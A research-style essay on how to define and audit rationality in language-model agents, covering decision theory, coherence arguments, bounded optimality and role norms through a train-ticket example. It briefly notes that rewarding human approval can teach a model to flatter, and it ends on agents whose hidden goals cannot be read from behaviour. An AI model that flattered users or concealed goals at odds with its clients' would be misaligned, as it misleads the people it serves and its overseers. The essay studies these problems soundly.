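# Specifying and auditing the rationality of learned AI systems in open settings

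## What it means to call a learned system rational

Rationality is the quality of believing and acting for good reasons. Philosophers have argued about it since Aristotle, economists built a mathematical theory of it in the twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed much of that theory to build "rational agents". The theory fits learned systems awkwardly because their behaviour comes from training on data or reward, and nobody wrote down how they should decide. The best-known learned systems today are large language models, which produce text, and the agents that companies build on them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on testing these models against the axioms of decision theory, observes that people increasingly use them to express beliefs, rank alternatives and recommend actions. Whether these outputs count as rational depends on which of several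 existing standards one applies.

### From predicting text to acting

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train one in stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. At each point in a text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a low probability, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside its network) to raise that probability. After weeks or months of pre-training, the model continues text well.

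Post-training then changes what the model tends to write. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum or working code. Reasoning models also learn through training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The Report gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model listed a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compared them with the clues, and answered correctly.

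To generate an answer, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities for the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, but the same prompt still usually doesn't give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines, 2025) describes running one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add, so the order of addition can slightly change a sum, and a server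 changes the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts matched, though generation became slower.

Each answer a learned system gives in a rationality test is one draw from a distribution, so two answers may contradict each other only because of random sampling.

An agent is a model together with tools and the software that connects them, which developers call scaffolding. Suppose the model outputs a request to search for trains to Lyon on Tuesday. The scaffolding runs the search and appends the timetable to the text, and the model predicts what comes next, which may be another search or an order to buy a ticket. Every step is still next-token prediction, but *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that prediction in such a loop can implement a policy, meaning a rule that maps situations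 to actions. The paper recommends specifying the whole deployed system, including its tools and sampling settings. A verdict on the model alone may not apply to the agent.

### Belief, action, and how the agent got there

An agent asked to buy a train ticket for a meeting that might move to another day can fail in two ways. It may misjudge how likely the meeting is to move, which is a failure of epistemic rationality, the kind that concerns beliefs. Or it may estimate the chance well and still buy the wrong ticket, which is a failure of practical rationality, the kind that concerns actions. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of how AI and three neighbouring disciplines use the word "rationality", traces this distinction back to Aristotle.

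Evaluators can also judge a system by its results or by its reasoning. An agent that buys the right ticket only because it was first in the list gets a good result without good reasoning, and it will probably buy the wrong one when the list changes. Researchers mostly judge results, since behaviour is easier to observe. Bad results are also ambiguous, because they may show that the system lacks an ability (competence, in the psychologists' term) or only that the test was a poor way to bring the ability out (performance).

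People want more from a rational system than reasoning in the narrow sense of drawing conclusions from premises. In *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) propose that a rational agent must ground its decisions in fact, avoid contradicting itself, ignore irrelevant context and be able to rank its options. They call these requirements necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could meet all of them and still choose badly.

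### Expected utility, with a train ticket

The prevailing account of practical rationality is expected utility theory. Its rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the highest total:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each u its utility, the number that stands for how good it is.

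Suppose an agent is buying a ticket for a traveller whose meeting may move to another day. A fixed ticket costs $80, but if the meeting moves, it is worthless and the traveller must buy a late replacement for $200. A flexible ticket costs $110 and is good for either day. If the agent puts the chance of a move at 20%, the fixed ticket costs 0.8 × $80 + 0.2 × $280 = $120 on average, so the agent should buy the flexible one. At 10%, the fixed ticket averages $100 and is the better buy. The average costs are equal at 15%.

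That calculation treats every dollar as equally important, which the theory doesn't require. To a traveller with $150 in the bank, a $280 bill may be far more than three and a half times as bad as an $80 one, so the flexible ticket could be the right choice even at 10%.

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a procedure for assigning such utility numbers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, and adjust the odds until they like the lottery exactly as much as Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale, with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1. The numbers 1, 4 and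 5 would work just as well, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

The procedure works only if the person's preferences hang together, and von Neumann and Morgenstern proved how much hanging together it takes. They needed four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or rates them equal.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
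- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some utility function. The theorem concerns the pattern of those preferences, so in principle a network could satisfy the axioms without calculating expected utility or containing anything that resembles a utility function.

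All of the axioms can be disputed. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. Many people deny that they would accept such a gamble, though they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The French economist Maurice Allais gave a counterexample to independence that is harder to dismiss. In it, people choose between two options before someone draws one of 100 tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky option pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people choose the safe option. If the $2,400 is then removed from the 66 tickets where both options pay it, the safe option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the risky option pays $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the risky option. This switch violates independence, because the same payoff was removed from both options. Yet the people who switch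 don't seem irrational, and decision theorists still disagree about what to conclude. A model that makes the same switch has therefore violated the axiom, but it may not have made a mistake.

### The money pump

The usual defence of transitivity is that agents who violate it can lose money for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a university candidate in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate's preferences form a cycle. They prefer full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank carries more prestige for only slightly less money, but they prefer assistant to full because it pays much more.

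The dean charges $20 per exchange. The candidate swaps the full contract for the assistant one, the assistant for the associate, and the associate for the full. They now hold the contract they started with and have $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

Gustafsson concedes that a candidate who knows what is coming can escape. They can foresee that they would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would return them to the full professorship with less money. They prefer the assistant post to that, so they stop after the first trade. But a cleverer dean can reverse the order, starting with a request for $20 to leave the full professorship in place and end the conversation. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if they refuse that too, for the assistant post. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer they would take assistant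 over full, so the middle offer is really a choice between associate and assistant, and they would take associate. That makes the opening offer a choice between associate and full minus $20. If they prefer full to associate by more than $20, their foresight leads them to pay for a post they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

Another way out is to redescribe the outcomes. Perhaps "the full professorship, bought when I could have had it free" is a different and worse thing than the full professorship less $20, and the candidate may refuse it. Gustafsson's answer is that with no limit on such redescription, any sequence of choices at all would count as rational. An auditor of AI agents runs into the same difficulty and has to settle beforehand which differences between two situations count as real ones. (Beliefs have their own version of the pump, the Dutch book, a set of bets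 at an agent's own odds that loses it money whatever happens.)

Passing these tests shows little about whether an agent chooses well. An agent that always books the most expensive ticket is coherent. *Revealed Rationality* notes that a model that satisfies every axiom acts on some well-defined set of probabilities and some utility function, but "both could be terrible".

### Four disciplines

Coherence is mainly the economist's idea of rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi set it beside three others:

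| Field | Rational reasoning | Rational behaviour | What counts as irrational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Consistent preferences | Maximising expected utility | Failing to maximise it, or inconsistent preferences |
| Philosophy | Justified beliefs | Justified actions and desires | Unjustified or inconsistent beliefs or actions |
| Psychology | Following the rules of logic and probability | Acting on such reasoning | Biases and rules of thumb, though psychologists dispute this |
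| AI | Correct inference | Acting for the best expected outcome | Actions that fail to maximise expected utility |

The entries look alike but can lead to different judgements of the same case. Suppose the travel agent is asked about the same trip on two days in slightly different words, and buys the flexible ticket on Monday and the fixed one on Tuesday. An economist would see inconsistent preferences. A philosopher would ask for the agent's reasons, since it may have learned something about the meeting overnight. Psychologists would split, as they have for decades in the "rationality wars". Followers of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky would suspect a bias, while followers of Gerd Gigerenzer would ask whether a quick rule of thumb had served the traveller well in that environment, a standard called ecological rationality. An AI researcher would probably work out which ticket had the lower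 expected cost. AI also has rival goals, because maximising expected utility at every step is infeasible in most environments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's alternatives include bounded optimality, which means running the best program that the available hardware and time allow.

Erratic behaviour alone is weak evidence that a system is irrational, because it can be good policy. A system that learns from rewards must sometimes try random actions to discover better ones, and in many games the best strategy is to randomise.

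### Trained to predict, judged on deciding

Language models raise a problem that the older disciplines did not face. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, but people read its output as they would read a person's words and often grade it with tests designed for people. For example, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on established rationality questionnaires from several fields. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this mismatch between training and evaluation the "GenAI Evaluation Paradox". If most texts that contain a puzzle give the popular wrong answer, a model that repeats it has predicted well even though it has reasoned badly. They suspect that nobody would think the same model irrational if it produced raw numbers instead of language.

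Some researchers distinguish errors that a model copies from its data, such as human biases, from errors that arise in other ways, such as invented facts and self-contradiction. Later training can add errors of the second kind. For example, rewarding a model for human approval can teach it to flatter.

This explains convincingly why such errors occur, but it is a weaker defence of the models, and it weakens further as post-training grows. Fine-tuning and human feedback change the probabilities learned in pre-training, and developers who reward a model for correct answers are training it, at least in part, for what its examiners measure. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi themselves remark that virtually no application of these models aims at next-token prediction alone. *Revealed Rationality* cites experiments in which models complied better with the axioms when they used more reasoning tokens.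 It also cites others in which language models revised their beliefs much better after training on the predictions of a Bayesian model, one that updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. Nor does a model's skill at predicting text help the traveller who has to buy a second ticket for $200. Examiners should say which standard a system has to meet, and why they chose it, before grading the system.

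### Open settings

The ticket problem was closed because it specified two options, two possible states of the world and a price for every combination. If the user instead says only "sort out my travel", the options might include a flight, a night bus, a video call or a request to move the meeting. The outcomes might include a missed connection, an expired passport, a rail strike or a 5 a.m. departure that the user would have refused if asked. Nobody listed these possibilities while building or testing the agent, and the agent may not think of them either. Decision theorists call this condition unawareness.

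An open setting is harder to deal with than ordinary uncertainty. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. He showed that preferences which obey a longer list of axioms determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities. But his construction starts from a table with a row for every possible action and a column for every possible state of the world, and no one can draw up that table for a request like "sort out my travel".

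Open settings also make testing less reliable, because an agent that buys the right ticket in a hundred closed problems may still handle the whole trip badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes building agents that can handle situations they never met in training as a key challenge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and how useful or risky they prove afterwards.

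That leaves three questions for anyone who gives such a system a real task. What standard should they use to call its behaviour rational when nobody can list the options? How far can they predict what it will do in everyday situations? How can an auditor find out which kind of rationality it shows, and whether that changes with context?

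## Theory: standards of rationality for open settings

Savage limited his theory to "small worlds", problems in which the decision maker can list every act, state and consequence beforehand. He called it "ridiculous" to apply the theory elsewhere (quoted in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2026), which rules out a request like "sort out my travel". The original ticket problem was a case of risk because the agent knew there was a 20% chance that the meeting would move. If the agent did not know that chance but could work it out from the organiser's past meetings, decision theorists would call the problem ambiguous, and more information would resolve the ambiguity. They reserve "uncertainty" for problems that are ill-defined, which are the "large worlds".

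Much of the theory doesn't work in open settings. The expected utility formula has one term for each outcome, so it leaves out any outcome the agent didn't think of. The probabilities of the outcomes it did think of add up to 100% only if there are no others. "The best option" has no clear meaning, because an unlisted option, such as a video call, might be better than every ticket on the list. Without a complete table of options and outcomes, an auditor also has no correct answer to check the agent's choice against. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that any large computer system meets unpredictable events, but an agent in an open environment also has to interpret descriptions of tools and situations, without a complete model of the task that covers what they will do.

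Savage's partial answer was to assume that a good small-world model already implicitly accounts for the missing detail, so spelling it out could never change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects this assumption and recommends enlarging the model as one goes, accepting that the choice may change. For example, an agent that has picked the $110 flexible ticket may well drop it after learning that flexible tickets aren't valid on the last train home.

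Whether a world is small also depends on who is deciding. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision maker with a limited number of memory states who guesses the true state of the world from the signals it receives. The world counts as big when it has many states relative to that memory. In some big worlds, the best strategy ignores certain states completely and uses the memory for the rest, but ignoring states is never the best strategy in a small world. So an agent that never considers a rail strike might be using its memory well. The result concerns a very simple machine, though, and an auditor would still have to find out whether this particular omission was sensible.

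Researchers have proposed at least six standards that might apply to an agent in an open setting, each of which requires someone to specify something first.

### Coherence

Some researchers claim that capable AI systems will end up coherent whether or not anyone intends it. The argument goes back to work by Steve Omohundro in 2007, and *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) is a well-known introduction to it. They argue that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They expect developers and competitors to weed out systems that waste resources in this way, and conclude that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility.

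Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, found that none of the theorems usually cited for the first step proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms to expected utility but does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern losses but constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences. Part of this dispute is about words, since all of these are theorems about coherence on a looser definition. The substantive point is that the step from incoherence to loss depends on money pumps, which need assumptions that could be false.

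Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may not prefer one to the other. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, they have a "preferential gap", which completeness forbids. An AI travel agent might have a gap between a night train and a flight because it doesn't know how the client weighs sleep against time. A $5 discount on the flight wouldn't make it prefer the flight.

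An agent with a gap in its preferences can lose money. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer although neither trade went against its preferences. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent following this policy keeps the album. The policy never forces it to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they are inconclusive for an agent with gaps.

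Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict AI behaviour, but finds the argument faulty elsewhere. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom may pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk of some disaster and just as much to avoid a risk a million times smaller, but that is not a guaranteed loss. Successful institutions can be exploitable, too. On a three-person company board, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Companies keep voting this way under fierce competition, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycle or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk of exploitation. Developers face a similar trade-off, since the effort of removing every cycle from a system's preferences could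 instead go into improving its understanding of the stock market. Even a perfectly coherent agent can still fall for a fraudster's lies.

A proof that advanced AI will maximise expected utility would not by itself let us predict its behaviour. As Gustafsson saw, any behaviour meets the standard if outcomes can be redescribed without limit. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* credits the researcher Rohin Shah with an extreme example, in which a creature twitching on the ground maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does.

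Bales still thinks the threat of exploitation will push AI systems some way towards maximizing expected utility, mainly in situations they meet often or where somebody is likely to exploit them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise concludes that there is some pressure in this direction, but no guarantee that systems will end up maximizing expected utility.

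An auditor who tests for coherence therefore has to say what the system might plausibly value, as well as which outcomes count as different. A preference cycle among those outcomes is then a violation. The verdict is less clear in an open setting, because both the money pump and Thornley's defence assume that the agent knows which offers are coming. An agent that buys a ticket and then meets an offer it could not foresee may lose money through ignorance, even if nothing is wrong with its preferences. Thornley's defence also requires the agent to remember which options it refused, and a language model loses that memory once the earlier text no longer fits into its input.

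### Bounded optimality and resource rationality

Expected utility theory ignores the cost of thinking. A chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, an example that Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use against AI research that aimed at being right in principle. An obvious reply is that the agent should also choose how long to think. But choosing that well takes thought, and it may be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian's solution, bounded optimality, is to judge whole programs instead of single decisions:

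l_opt = argmax over l in L(M) of Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine and L(M) is the set of programs it can run. E is an environment the agent may face, p(E) is its probability, and V is the value of what happens when program l runs on M in E. "Argmax" means the program with the highest sum. Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs the machine can run.

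Suppose an agent can pay $1 to search once more for a cheaper ticket, with a 10% chance of saving $40. The search gains 0.1 × $40 − $1 = $3 on average, so the agent should make it. A search loses money on average when the chance of success is below 2.5%. If every failed search halves the chance, the second search gains $1 on average, the third breaks even and the fourth loses 50 cents.

Comparing programs is useful when the agent also has to pay to work out the odds. Suppose it can spend $3.50 on computation to learn with certainty whether the first search will succeed. It then searches only if the search will succeed, and gains 0.1 × $39 − $3.50 = $0.40 on average. A simpler program that always searches once, without estimating anything, gains $3 on average.

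An uncertain deadline can also favour a faster, lower-quality program. Russell and Subramanian consider a deadline equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. By their formula, a seven-second procedure with a quality of 0.7 has a 30% chance of finishing in time, which gives it an expected value of 0.21. A five-second procedure with a quality of 0.5 has a 50% chance, which gives it an expected value of 0.25.

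Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to the human mind. Among all the rules of thumb a brain can run, the resource-rational one has the best balance of result and effort:

h* = argmax over h in H of ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] )

H is the set of available rules, u(result) is the utility of the resulting decision, and the cost covers the time and mental capacity that the rule takes away from other tasks. This formula assumes all outcomes and their probabilities are known. Lieder and Griffiths therefore add a real-world version, in which the rule only has to be the best one given the information so far.

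They present resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, not as a new norm for judging people. This caution is wise, because almost any behaviour is optimal under some assumption about what the agent's resources are worth. For example, an agent that skips the $1 search is resource-rational if the search would also tie up attention worth more than $3. Auditors of AI systems have an advantage over psychologists because they can measure the tokens, seconds and dollars that a run uses, but they still have to decide how much each of these is worth before they look at the choices. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers a formal language for such cases, in which the model of the decision includes how the agent forms its memories.

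To show that an agent violates bounded optimality, an auditor has to produce a program that does better on the same machine. Showing that no such program exists is far harder. Eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify the best one for chess. Open settings add a worse problem, because the formula needs a list of environments with their probabilities, and nobody has one for a request like "sort out my travel". The search example avoided this problem because the 10% was given.

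### Learners whose hypotheses may be wrong

An agent might learn those probabilities from experience. The standard guarantees for learning agents assume that one of the agent's initial hypotheses is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. The world is far more complex than the agent, so any set of hypotheses that included an exact description of it would be too large to handle.

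Lack of computing power alone can make an agent's beliefs incoherent. The laws of probability require logically equivalent statements to have the same probability, but discovering that two statements are equivalent may take years of computation. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for this situation, called logical induction. The reasoner's probabilities act as prices in a market for mathematical statements. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited amount. Any pattern of errors that such a trader could exploit forever must therefore disappear. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no useful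 estimate of how much computation a task will take.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for choices, whereas logical induction concerns beliefs. In the paper's example, one option pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π, such as the 10¹⁰⁰th, is 1 and nothing if it is 0, while the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is infeasible. Taking the 0.6 is clearly sensible, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that explains why.

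Their agent faces a long series of such choices and consults a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total by which rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions keeps growing.

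In the π problem, one hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. Because this promise is always accurate, the agent cannot reject the hypothesis forever and must eventually estimate at least 0.6. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do that only by taking the sure payment almost every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that uses an auction. Hypotheses bid for the right to decide by promising a reward. The winner pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time, so that it can bid again.

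These agents avoid Dutch books in the long run, even if none of their hypotheses is a true description of the world. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, so it allows any finite run of bad decisions, and no finite audit could prove a violation. The agents also learn to maximise only the current round's reward, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

Appel and Kosoy take another approach and let hypotheses be vague. Their models assign to each action a whole set of probability distributions, and nature may pick any of them each time, even maliciously. One of their examples is a household robot. It can predict fairly well how objects will move, but for the people around it no single distribution will do. The agent values each action a at its worst case:

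f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[reward]

M(a) is the set of distributions μ that the model allows for action a. Suppose the travel agent knows only that the chance of the meeting moving is between 5% and 30%. The fixed ticket then costs between $90 and $140 on average, and the flexible one costs $110, so the flexible ticket has the lower worst-case average cost. If a tighter model also holds, in which the chance is never above 10%, the fixed ticket costs at most $100 on average, and the agent should learn to buy it.

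Appel and Kosoy measure failure by regret, which is the reward that the best worst-case choice would have guaranteed minus the reward the agent collects. For one standard class of problems, they prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so after a hundred times as many rounds, the average regret per round is about a tenth of what it was. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it needs a fixed set of actions and observations with a known reward for every combination. The guarantee also assumes many rounds, but an agent may face some decisions only once, with no chance to apply what it learns from a mistake.

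### Growing awareness

None of these methods can add a video call to a list that lacks it. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't either, because it only moves probability between possibilities that the agent already recognises.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule for updating probabilities when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent makes room for it by shrinking all the old probabilities in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the agent gave the meeting an 80% chance of staying put and a 20% chance of moving, then realises that a rail strike might cancel it and gives this a probability of 10%. The old probabilities fall to 72% and 18%, which are still in a ratio of four to one.

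To apply the rule, an auditor needs a record of the agent's earlier probabilities. The agent violates the rule if the ratio between two of them changes without new evidence. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and it is wrong when the new possibility affects how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, the agent may never have considered that the date might be a public holiday. Once it does, a move becomes more likely relative to staying put, so the ratio should change. The agent could also prepare for surprises by reserving 5% for "something else", but it doesn't know how bad that would be, so it has no utility to multiply by the 5%.

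Computer scientists have treated the same problem as one of building and revising models. In *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013), a program builds small-world models by rules of thumb and revises them, while decision theory keeps the beliefs and choices within each model consistent. The paper gives conditions under which the successive models converge to the probabilities of the larger world. Revision creates a risk that an earlier and a later choice could together guarantee a loss. *Defeasible Decisions* dismisses this danger by arguing that nobody who had committed to the first choice would also make the second, which is a fair reply for an agent that remembers its commitments.

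It is hard to say what unawareness is in a language model. A model trained on millions of news articles has processed many reports of rail strikes, yet it may not mention the possibility of one when it plans a trip. An auditor could mention strikes, without giving any evidence that one is coming, and check whether the ratios between the probabilities the model assigns to other outcomes change.

### Ecological rationality

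The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people "satisfice", meaning that they take the first option that is good enough rather than searching for the best one. Lieder and Griffiths describe someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. The second one pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so they take it without looking at the other five. An AI travel agent could likewise buy the first ticket under $120 that arrives the evening before, without knowing what other tickets exist.

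Gigerenzer's ecological rationality grew out of this idea. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, recommend it for AI agents. They argue that when the possible states and outcomes are not known in advance, the optimal solution is ill-defined and probability estimates may become meaningless. Simple rules can still work, such as tallying, which counts the points in favour of each option without weighting them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite research on when such rules are accurate if an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. They can be accurate when one option is at least as good as its rival on every feature, or when the most important feature outweighs all the others together.

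Fu and Sridharan tested the approach on an assistant in a simulated home. A user might ask it to put a fruit on the table when there are apples, oranges and bananas in the kitchen. The assistant scores the candidates with simple rules based on the user's habits and the conversation so far, and asks a question only when it needs to. It consistently outperformed language-model baselines. However, the evidence covers one narrow task, and the study used GPT-5.1, which newer models have overtaken. Fu and Sridharan also warn that models with many adjustable parameters tend to fit noise in their data. This is a weak general argument for simple rules, because large language models have billions of parameters and still handle many new tasks.

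Ecological and bounded rationality sometimes agree. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adaptive threshold is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which information is costly. But the two standards require an auditor to specify different things. To judge a satisficing agent by ecological rationality, the auditor has to specify its threshold, the features it looks at and the kind of environment it will work in. The agent violates the standard if an equally simple rule does better in that environment, or if it keeps its rule after the environment has changed. During a holiday week when every ticket costs $150, an agent with a fixed limit of $120 will keep searching and never buy. Raising the limit after each failure would help, but somebody has to decide how fast. An auditor also can't easily judge how well a rule fits an environment that nobody has seen yet.

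### The norms of a role

A good human travel agent follows rules that have little to do with utility, such as getting permission before spending a client's money, disclosing commissions, and asking before buying anything non-refundable. Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose a standard of this kind for AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences capture human values poorly and that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. In their view, an AI system should follow the norms of its social role, such as assistant, and the people the system affects should negotiate those norms.

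Judging an agent by the norms of its role suits open settings because many norms apply whatever happens. An agent can follow the rule "ask before spending more than $200" even if it didn't foresee the strike that made the trip expensive. Someone has to write down the role, its norms and which norm takes priority when two conflict. An agent that breaks a norm has failed even if the outcome is good, as when it buys a non-refundable ticket without asking and the client is delighted.

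Role norms leave many choices open, such as which of two permitted tickets to buy. They can also conflict, as when the last seat is about to sell and the client isn't answering. Some AI systems fill roles that no human has held, so there are no settled norms to borrow. An economist might also object that role norms are a code of conduct and have little to do with rationality. They are closer to the philosopher's idea of justified action. In practice, role norms probably work best as limits within which an agent applies one of the other standards.

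### Recht's objection

Norms and most requests to language models are expressed in ordinary language. In *The Rationality of the Language Machines*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2026) argues that this is a problem for any attempt to call such models rational, because mathematical rationality requires unambiguous language and natural language is always ambiguous and changing. Recht grants that a language model can write excellent optimisation code and will program a Bayesian decision procedure on request. But most people use the chatbot as a consultant instead, and Recht thinks its advice is closer to that of a fortune-telling toy than to the result of a calculation.

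The request "find me a cheap way to get there" could mean the lowest fare, the lowest cost for the whole trip including a hotel, or just nothing extravagant. Two agents could translate it into different formulas, each solve their own correctly, and buy different tickets, and checking the mathematics would not reveal a mistake by either.

The objection is strong against anyone who grades such answers by a formula without defending the translation. If a model chooses differently when an auditor rewords a problem, the auditor must show that the two wordings mean the same thing before calling the model inconsistent. The objection is weaker as a general claim, because some statements are less ambiguous than others. "The fixed ticket costs $80" leaves little to interpret, and people apply even vague norms such as "don't waste the client's money" every day with reasonable agreement. Recht also complains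 that chatbots still make glaring logical errors, but if they do, that is a failure to meet the standard and doesn't count against the standard itself.

The six standards compare as follows:

| Standard | What it requires | What somebody must write down first | What a violation looks like | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Preferences that fit a single utility function | Which outcomes count as different, and what the agent may plausibly value | A cycle, or a sure loss on offers the agent could foresee | Any behaviour passes if the outcomes are described freely enough |
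| Bounded optimality and resource rationality | The best program or rule for the available hardware and time | The machine, the costs, the utility function, and the environments with their probabilities | A rival program that does better on the same machine | Nobody can list the environments, and assumed costs can excuse almost anything |
| Learning guarantees | Errors or regret that shrink with experience | The hypotheses, the actions and the rewards | Regret above the proven bound; for guarantees in the limit, no finite test can show one | One-off decisions, and options missing from the list |
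| Growing awareness | Stable ratios between old probabilities when a new possibility appears | The agent's earlier probabilities | A ratio that changes without new evidence | New possibilities that bear on the old ones |
| Ecological rationality | A simple rule that fits its environment | The threshold, the features and the type of environment | An equally simple rule does better, or the agent keeps its rule after conditions change | Environments that nobody has seen yet |
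| Role norms | Conduct that fits the agent's social role | The role, its norms and their order of priority | A breach, even one that turns out well | Choices among permitted options, and roles without settled norms |

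## Theory: what behaviour can reveal about an agent

An auditor can apply most of these standards only after working out what the agent wants and believes. For example, buying the flexible ticket is a sensible way to save money only if the agent thinks the meeting is likely enough to move, and the purchase alone doesn't show this. Observing more purchases sometimes helps, but even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to determine its goals, beliefs and rationality.

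### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Suppose the auditor watches thousands of bookings and finds that the agent always buys the fixed ticket when the chance of a move is below 15% and the flexible one when it is above. Several kinds of agent would buy the same tickets. The most obvious is an agent that wants to save the client's money and is good at it. Another wants to waste the client's money but always picks the option worst for its own goal. A third wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, and a fourth wants comfort and wrongly believes that the cheaper ticket always comes with the better seat.

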